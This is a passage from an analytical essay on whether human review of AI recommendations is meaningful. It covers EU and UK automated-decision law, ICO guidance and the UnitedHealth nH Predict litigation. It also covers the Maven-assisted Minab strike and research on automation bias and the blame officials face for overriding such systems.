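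A judge could satisfy this last requirement too easily. In the farming experiment, analysts readily gave reasons for choices that a coin flip had largely determined. Similarly, a judge who has seen "high risk" will usually find something in the file that supports a longer sentence, and her written reasons won't show whether she would have chosen that sentence without the score.

### When independence conflicts with loyalty

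None of these texts specifies how much weight a professional should give a recommendation she thinks is wrong. Making her responsible seems to imply that she should follow her own view, even though this can be bad for the patient. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree about 100 patients. The system is right about 60 of them, the doctor is right about 25, and neither is right about the other 15. If she always follows her own diagnosis, 35 more patients get the wrong one than if she always follows the system's.

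The conflict is smaller if independent judgment includes judging whom to rely on. A family doctor who accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan hasn't given up her independence, because she knows roughly what radiologists get right and would question a report that didn't fit the patient. She could rely on a diagnostic system in the same way if it had a better record than hers on similar cases and she had checked that nothing unusual about the patient made that record a poor guide. The same reasoning applies to the bar association's example of the contracts. However, the doctor can do this only if someone has measured the system's record, and preferably her own, on cases where her diagnosis and the system's differ.

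### Article 22 in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Until it changed the law, Britain used almost the same wording, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces.

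If any human step meant that a decision was not "solely" automated, an office could escape the rule by having someone click "accept". The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans. Lenders then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A prediction can therefore count as a decision under EU law even if it comes with no recommendation and another organisation signs the refusal.

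In the best-known penalty under Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 for decisions in which, according to the authority, no human took part. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or who had low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The case covered incidents from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

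The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, described a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber disputes this and has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that its policies include human review, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

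Even if the fine survives the appeal, it will not settle how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found no human involvement and so did not have to decide whether a manager who approves 200 deactivations an hour is genuinely taking part. If a court accepts that people did review some cases, that question will matter much more, and Uber will need evidence of what the reviewers did.

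### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 with new text in *Data protection and privacy*, Part 5 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

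Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means in many more circumstances. In return, Article 22C requires them to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive information such as health data. An organisation can use that information in a solely automated decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a contract requires the decision or the law requires or authorises it.

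This rule has an awkward effect in the case of Marsh, who missed a benefits deadline because he was in hospital. If the office's system uses his hospital dates, the office has to meet the conditions for health data before automating the decision, but those conditions don't apply if the system uses only the date his form arrived. An office that wanted to avoid legal trouble might therefore leave out the information that could excuse him.

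If the officer's involvement was only a formality, the decision is unlawful in the EU unless an exception applies. In Britain, the office may still have been allowed to make the decision, but it owed Marsh the four safeguards. An office that wrongly believed its staff were reviewing cases has probably not provided those safeguards.

Under Article 22D, a minister can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that set out whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to accept or exclude one-click approvals.

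For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much lower standard. A decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an analyst could have opened the file but never did.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

The British regulator's fullest account of the test is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March in which "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. It sets out five conditions, which are not meant to be exhaustive. The person should:

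- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision before the organisation acts on it. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because the designers finish their work before any real case arrives. Spot checks are not enough either, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

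The draft is stricter on this point than the bar association, which lets a lawyer test an AI tool on a sample of contracts. The difference is justified because the contract summaries help the lawyer form a judgment she still has to make, while a benefits officer who approves a recommendation to stop someone's payment is making the decision itself.

The officer with 60 cases has time to read only 21 files. If she approves the other 39 recommendations unread, her office has made 39 solely automated decisions, even though her name is on all 60. It owes each of those 39 claimants the safeguards for such decisions. Lund, the official who rejected ten recommendations at random, was not meaningfully involved in any of his 100 cases, including the ten he overrode.

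In its recruitment inquiry, the ICO found evidence of the same mixture of human and automated decisions, particularly when managers had many applications to get through. Its *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Her rejections of the red candidates are therefore automated decisions, even though she makes human decisions about the green ones.

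Employers can either involve people meaningfully in each decision or automate it and provide the safeguards. If they mistake an empty review for a real one and so do neither, they break the law. Official statistics probably miss many such cases. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making. The ICO infers that many other systems retain some human involvement. But the survey relied on what businesses reported, and the ICO's recruitment findings suggest that businesses often misclassify their systems.

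A reviewer can also meet all five conditions and still make an avoidable mistake. The claimant who was staying with her sister had explained this by phone, but nobody recorded the call. An officer could carefully consider all the data behind the recommendation and still stop the claimant's payment. The conditions concern the officer's authority, training and attention to the evidence presented, and none clearly requires the officer to look for evidence the system never had.

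The regulator's earlier advice dealt more with pressure at work. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers needed to be confident that their employer would not penalise them for overriding the system. The regulator also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Without the second condition, organisations would have to flag Pratt, who agrees with 90% of recommendations after reading every file.

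The 2026 guidance is not yet final. The ICO's list of guidance in development, *Technology*, gives the publication date as "Winter 2026", and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from 13 November, still describes the AI and ADM guidance as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator will have to take that code into account when it enforces the law. In October it asked companies for evidence on AI agents to help with the code, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). One of the harder problems for the code will be how the test applies to an agent that has drafted a whole case for approval.

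### The duty to inquire

If the officer is meaningfully involved, Article 22C does not apply, however strongly the recommendation influenced her, but other law still applies. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that one existing duty of public authorities fits this situation well.

The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council decided to keep its selective grammar schools, so it had to choose pupils for them within a few months. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State concluded that the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools.

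In the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and a selection process could have flaws without being unreasonable. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

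A system recommends that a benefits officer suspend a claimant's benefits. The officer knows that two letters to the claimant came back, but not why. If she treats the returned letters as proof that the claimant no longer qualifies, she makes much the same mistake as the minister.

Huq would extend the inquiry from the facts of the case to the AI system. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should have made reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable for that purpose. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the output. A benefits agency that stops payments on a system's advice might need to know whether anyone had tested it on claimants who had recently been in hospital, but would need to know much less if it used the system only to sort the post.

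This is more practical than expecting each officer to discover the system's faults in seven minutes. The agency could investigate the system properly once and give its staff the results. Officers would still need to consider whether a particular claimant was unlike the people in the tests.

But the duty is limited. Huq describes a later case, *Plantagenet Alliance*, in which the court held that the authority mainly decides for itself how much to investigate. The law may not require further inquiries even when they would be sensible. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. However, in *Balajigari*, the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. An officer applying an undefined phrase such as "good cause" has a fair amount of discretion.

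The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the ordinary standard is demanding enough when AI contributes heavily to a decision, and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq replies that no new standard is necessary, because information about a system can become essential when an authority relies substantially on that system. Courts could adopt this approach more easily, but they would still be as reluctant to second-guess officials. Huq is making a proposal, and does not report a ruling that has applied the duty to AI in this way. Because the duty is part of public law, it would not help people who deal only with private employers or banks.

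A related rule of English law limits how rigidly a public office can follow its software. A public body with discretion may adopt a general policy, but it must be willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry refused investment grants for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal because the ministry could have a firm policy as long as it was willing to consider the company's arguments. By analogy, a benefits office could follow its system in nearly every case, but it could not refuse to hear why Marsh's form was late.

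### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to make oversight possible through the design of the system. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and courts. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
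- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

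Most of these duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do. A benefits system with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button might be lawfully designed even if an officer accepted every recommendation unread. The organisation might still break Article 26, if it gave her too little support, or Article 22 of the GDPR, if her involvement was only a formality.

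The requirement about automation bias is the weakest part of Article 14. Officials can learn in an hour's training that people over-trust machines and still over-trust them without noticing, much as the estate agents didn't notice that a false asking price had influenced them. A better test would measure how often overseers catch errors planted in realistic cases, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate.

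### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green argued that the government oversight policies he surveyed have two basic flaws. They assign people tasks, such as spotting a system's mistakes and correcting its biases, that the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. They also promise a safeguard that does not work, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, and for agencies and vendors to shift blame to the front-line staff who operate them.

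The evidence on bail supports the first claim, since most judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to override. The child protection studies from Colorado and Allegheny County are more encouraging, so "cannot" is too strong as a general verdict. But lawmakers who require a human reviewer everywhere assume an ability that varies greatly from one office to another.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected without the promise of human review. Some cases do fit it. In the Dutch benefits scandal, manual checks by officials did not protect the families. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court allowed a score whose maker kept its workings secret, partly because judges would have discretion to disagree with it. If most judges use that discretion badly, it gives little reason to trust the score.

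Green proposes to start with the institution instead of the reviewer. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that justification and evidence and reject the system. Suppose a benefits agency tests its officers on 200 realistic files, 20 of which contain a wrong recommendation, and they catch only three. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not cite their review as a protection for claimants. It would have to improve the review, find another safeguard or give up the system.

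The existing rules contain small parts of this. Huq's version of the duty to inquire would require authorities to learn about a system before relying on it, but not to prove that their staff can correct it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, recommends that organisations track what happens when people ask for a human review. If reviewers regularly change the decisions, something may be wrong with the system. This evidence is useful, but organisations get it only after the system has made mistakes about real people.

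Green's test of planting errors works for facts, such as a wrong date, but a judgment call may have no agreed error to catch. Catching errors is also only one reason to involve a person. Someone has to be able to hear a new fact, explain the decision and answer for it, and an officer can be worth having for this even if she rarely improves on the system's predictions. That is a much stronger reason to make someone available to each claimant than to have someone sign every decision.

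### The person on the other side of the decision

Most of these rules concern the person operating the system. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) thinks this emphasis is misplaced. Ji accepts that it matters whether a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgment with AI support, but considers it central that the person subject to that judgment can still understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji makes the point briefly, in a conceptual paper about how AI influences major life choices, and does not test it.

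There is also a practical argument for it, since affected people often have the private information that would justify an override. The claimant at her sister's house knows why her letters came back, and Marsh knows that he could barely leave his bed. An officer can read the whole file without discovering either fact, but might learn it from a single conversation.

Under the draft British guidance, organisations that automate decisions must let people supply information that the organisation missed, and should have reviewers consider it along with the original data. They must also explain the particular decision, because a claimant would not know what to challenge from a general description of how the system works.

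An explanation can still be too narrow to help. Researchers have developed ways to tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. Ji objects that these methods usually start from a goal that someone else has set. Marsh might be told, accurately, that his payment would have continued if his form had arrived by day 28, but this doesn't help him because he could not have sent it by then. He needs a chance to challenge how the office applied its rule, by arguing that his illness was "good cause".

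British law is oddly uneven here. Article 22C entitles Marsh to information about the decision, a human review and a way to contest it if software alone stops his payment, but not if an officer reads the file for five minutes and accepts the same recommendation. As a benefits claimant, he can still appeal to a tribunal. A job applicant whom a manager rejects on a system's advice usually has no comparable appeal, unless she can show discrimination or some other legal wrong. The law rests on the assumption that meaningful human involvement is enough protection, which Green disputes.

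A right to object also works only if people use it. Suppose an office wrongly stops 60 payments. If a third of the claimants object and reviewers correct three-quarters of the cases they see, 15 people get their payments restored and 45 do not. Those who don't object may well be the people who most need help, such as someone recovering from an operation. Ji notes that disadvantaged people often know less about how institutions work and are least able to cope with the consequences of a wrong decision.

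Delay makes this worse. Under the draft guidance, an organisation must respond within a month, or three if the request is complex. Uber drivers lost their income from the platform as soon as the company deactivated their accounts, and a family on benefits may be unable to pay its rent while it waits. Contacting the claimant before the payment stops would avoid much of this harm and give the officer the missing fact while she could still use it.

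## Workload, targets and blame in organisations

An officer can phone a claimant before stopping his payment only if her employer gives her time for the call and does not penalise her for the delay. Because employers control many conditions like these, they can take away most of an officer's discretion without changing the rule that gives her the final say.

### Making overrides impractical

The simplest way for an organisation to take away reviewers' discretion in practice is to give them too little time for each case. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna, in which the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna denies wrongdoing. If the allegation is true, the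 doctors had full authority over every claim but no time to read any of them.

A target for agreement has a similar effect, even on staff who have plenty of time. Suppose a manager wants officers to agree with the system in 95 of every 100 cases, and the system is wrong in ten. An officer who spots all ten mistakes can correct only five without missing her target. Once she has used her five overrides, she has little reason to read the remaining files. A minimum number of overrides would also distort decisions, because staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random, as Lund did.

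People can retain discretion even when only overrides require approval or a written reason. Allegheny County's hotline workers still declined about a third of the investigations labelled mandatory, and Kentucky judges overrode roughly half of the recommendations against money bail. The extra step probably matters more when staff are short of time, or when managers count each override against the person who made it.

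### nH Predict and the 1% target

The best-known dispute about such pressure concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients to predict a length of stay and a discharge date.

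A prediction like this does not determine when the insurer should stop paying, but the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had required staff to keep to it. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Healthcare Dive reports that STAT found UnitedHealth's insurance arm had pressed employees to deny payment for care beyond the predicted date.

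The plaintiffs rely on STAT's reporting and also allege that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the prediction, whether or not the patient needed more care. UnitedHealth denied these allegations in its *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025). Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that physicians decide what care is medically necessary and that nH Predict does not make adverse coverage decisions (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). Optum describes the tool as a guide that patients' carers and providers use to plan recovery.

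Both accounts could be true. A physician could make every coverage decision, as Optum says, and still have little choice if the staff who prepared the case had to meet a 1% target. That target would turn the prediction into a recommendation to stop paying on a certain day.

How strict the target was depends on whether managers applied it to each patient or to the average, which the plaintiffs' description leaves unclear. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so a single extra day would break a target applied to each patient. If the target applied to the average, staff with 100 such patients could add 20 days in all, or more if other patients went home early. Each patient who got extra days would then leave fewer for the rest.

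An average target would do little harm if the predictions were right on average. But suppose the tool had learned from healthier patients, and the current ones typically needed 22 days instead of 20. The target would allow an average of only 20.2, so staff would typically have to end care almost two days too early. Experienced staff are well placed to notice an error that affects so many patients, but the target would prevent them from correcting it.

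It would also hide the error. If payment stops on day 20, many patients leave on day 20 because they cannot afford to stay. In the records, the tool's prediction of the length of stay would then look almost perfect.

### The lawsuit so far

The first named patient in the lawsuit is Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Healthcare Dive's summary of the claim, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility care after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice. His family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. UnitedHealth admits that he was injured and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial, but denies wrongdoing.

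Lokken's family and others sued in November 2023. In early 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked several of their state-law claims. He let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to deal fairly under it. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the question is whether the company kept that promise.

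In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused UnitedHealth's request to limit discovery at first to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named patients (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The judge ordered the company to produce documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not its source code. UnitedHealth must also produce evaluation, pay and discipline records for the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about rehabilitation. These records could show whether the 1% target existed in the form the plaintiffs describe, and what happened to people who missed it.

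The order settles very little about what UnitedHealth did. The judge expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. She did accept the company's evidence that it uses the tool only for skilled nursing facilities, not for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

She also cited a figure from investigators for a US Senate subcommittee, who reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for all post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the tool caused the denials or that they were wrong. The rate also covers care in the two kinds of hospital where the company does not use the tool.

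The case has moved slowly since. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines in May in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). In August, the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that motions to certify a class, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients, were still to come. The plaintiffs also want compensation for inflated premiums, arguing that customers paid for a review by professionals that they did not get.

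According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), on 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence against that theory, based on a doctrine that protects prices filed with a regulator. She also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. By then, no court had found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage, or that UnitedHealth had punished staff for departing from it. A parallel case against Humana, another insurer that used the tool, is also at an early stage, and its *Scheduling Order* (2025) allows arguments over class certification to run until 22 December 2026.

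### Overturned denials and the tool's error rate

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on their allegation that more than 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. UnitedHealth denies the allegation, but even if it is true, it does not establish a 90% error rate.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims and 100 of the denials are wrong. Fifty of the wrongly denied patients appeal and win, while only five of the other 900 appeal, and all five lose. Appeals would then overturn 50 of the 55 appealed denials, or 91%, although only 10% of all denials were wrong. The same appeal results could also occur if the share of wrong denials were much higher than 10%, because some patients with a strong case are too ill to appeal or do not know how.

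According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%, because nobody reviewed the 88% that were not appealed.

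The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. The 12% figure is therefore a better guide to Medicare Advantage, though it covers many services besides rehabilitation.

A denial can also be wrong when the tool's prediction is right, for example if the tool correctly predicts that a patient needs 20 days but a reviewer misapplies the plan's rules. An appeal may succeed because the doctor sends new records that neither the tool nor the reviewer had. And the tool could predict too long a stay for some patients, who would have no reason to appeal.

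The insurer could measure the tool's error rate by picking patients at random, including some it never denied, and asking independent clinicians how much care each needed. A high overturn rate is a strong reason to do this. If UnitedHealth was losing nine out of ten appeals, it should at least have wanted to know about the patients who did not appeal.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Military targeting involves the same pressures over a much shorter time. O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software that combines intelligence and supports command decisions. After a month, they had struck 13,000 targets.

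A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had divided the work equally and reviewed every target that day, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The actual time per target depends on how many people worked in parallel and how many targets they had approved before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that their targets are legitimate military ones, and that this leads to mistakes.

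One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from 157, according to a UN mission, to at least 175. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described the strike as the result of an American "targeting error".

The cause of that error is not settled. O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials attribute the error to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Much of the detail comes from Bloomberg. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, who also mentioned old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline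 overstates this, because the officials named AI as only one of several causes.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both claims could be true in a narrow sense, since software can process an old record as designed and still recommend a school as a target.

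The possible causes point to different remedies. If the images were out of date, an analyst could have studied them for an hour without seeing a school, so she needed newer images more than extra time. If someone ignored a warning, the organisation failed to get information that one person held to whoever could stop the strike. If analysts trusted Maven too much, more time might have helped, but only if they had something to check it against. An official account would need to establish which of these happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reported that the military had put off one of its reviews.

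People can be overloaded without AI. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which killed 290 people. Investigators blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster, and that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

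The number of strikes can also become a goal in itself. Feldstein thinks American leaders confused speed and scale with military success. By July, the commander of US forces in the region had reportedly warned Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. When an organisation judges itself by how many targets it hits, an analyst who pauses over a doubtful target lowers the number her superiors are watching.

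### The moral crumple zone

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, this leaves open how much that person knew, how long they had to decide and whether they could realistically have refused. But it suggests that the public might blame that person.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

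One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots' response put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that accounts focusing on those errors neglect how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of what was happening. They had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the plane was hardest to fly.

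Experiments give her idea some support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine.

Involving a machine can also protect someone from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran a laboratory experiment in which people delegated a task either to another person or to a machine. When the result harmed others, those who had delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily.

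The two results are compatible because they concern people in different positions. The driver is the last person who could have prevented the harm, while the delegator has handed the task to something else. In an organisation, the official who signs is more like the driver, and the executive who bought the software and set the workload is more like the delegator. If people judge real organisations the same way, which neither experiment tested directly, they will tend to blame the official.

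### Blame for overriding and for accepting

An official deciding whether to override an AI recommendation also wants to know how others will judge each possible mistake. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation of standard or unusual care. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce how harshly they judged the doctor.

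Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found a clearer penalty for disagreeing with AI in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed. If an AI system had found the bleed, 73% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care. The figure was 50% if the AI had missed it too, and 56% if he had not used AI. The difference between 50% and 56% could easily be due to chance, so agreeing with the AI gave him little or no protection compared with working alone.

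Some of that difference is fair, because a radiologist who sees an AI warning has a reason to look again. But the participants, unlike the radiologist, knew that the warning was right. The study also leaves out the opposite error, in which a radiologist accepts a false alarm. That error may send a healthy patient for needless tests but rarely ends in a lawsuit, so radiologists have a legal incentive to accept every warning. The penalty for disagreeing was smaller when participants learned that half of the system's alarms were false.

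These results make it reasonable for a professional to expect worse treatment after an unsuccessful override than after accepting bad advice. However, they come from members of the public judging invented cases, and do not show how juries or managers behave or whether fear of blame changes what doctors do.

A short calculation shows how strong that incentive could be. Let q be the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let A be the penalty an official faces for accepting a wrong recommendation, R the penalty for rejecting a correct one, and d the cost to her of any override, right or wrong, such as an extra form or a missed target. If she thinks only of her own position, she will override when:

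q > (R + d) / (R + A)

This works like the benefits office's threshold, but is based on the official's own penalties instead of the harm to others. If she is penalised nine times as heavily for a failed override as for an accepted error, and overriding has no other drawback for her, she will override only when she is at least 90% sure the recommendation is wrong. Given 100 recommendations that each have an 80% chance of being wrong, she would accept them all and make about 80 mistakes, compared with about 20 if she overrode them all.

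If d, the burden of overriding, is as large as A, she has no discretion left, because she will accept even a recommendation that she knows is wrong. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth's staff were in this position because they faced discipline for any departure from a recommendation, even if the patient needed more care.

An employer can create the same imbalance without intending to. Suppose it penalises both mistakes equally but learns of a wrongly accepted denial only when the patient appeals, while the extra days the official approves always show up in the monthly costs. If 12% of wrongly denied patients appeal, the expected penalty for wrongly accepting a denial is 0.12 times the penalty for wrongly overriding one, so the official will override only when she is at least 89% sure that the denial is wrong (1/1.12).

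The imbalance can also reverse after a scandal over blind trust in software, when officials may fear accepting a wrong recommendation more than rejecting a correct one. If the penalty for the first mistake is nine times as heavy, they will override once they see a 10% chance of error, and so reject many correct recommendations. A good employer would therefore make the penalty for each mistake reflect the harm it does, rather than simply aim for more overrides. Most officials also care about the people whose cases they decide, which weakens the effect of these incentives, but an organisation that relies on staff to act against their own interests will lose some of those who are willing to.

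### Measures for organisations

Some experimental evidence supports holding people accountable for the quality of their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others. An employer could apply this by reviewing whether staff made sound decisions rather than how often they agreed with the system. However, students in a simulator differ greatly from hotline workers, and no field trial has compared the two kinds of review.

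Adding a second reviewer is a popular safeguard, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same researchers and Rosenblatt, found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding these mistakes. The Colorado trial did not test whether team discussion helped or whether it mattered that staff faced no penalty for ignoring the score.

The only evidence for giving officers more time per case is indirect. It comes from the laboratory finding that people under time pressure anchor on a score. Even so, before setting a workload, an office can work out how many files its officers have time to read, and decide openly what happens to the rest.

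The other measures that follow from these cases are untested. One is to audit a random sample of accepted recommendations, including decisions that nobody appealed. In the earlier calculation, if audits and appeals together revealed half of the wrongly accepted denials, the official would override once she was 67% sure instead of 89%. Another is to make accepting and overriding take equal effort. Asking officers for a reason in every case would probably produce stock phrases, so an office might ask for a reason in a random tenth of cases, whether the officer accepted or overrode the recommendation.

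An organisation could investigate the conditions behind a mistake as well as the person who signed off on the decision. Investigators would record how many cases she had that day, what targets applied to her and what happened to colleagues who had overridden the system. This would make it harder for managers to blame her for failures she had little control over, although managers would usually order the investigation themselves.

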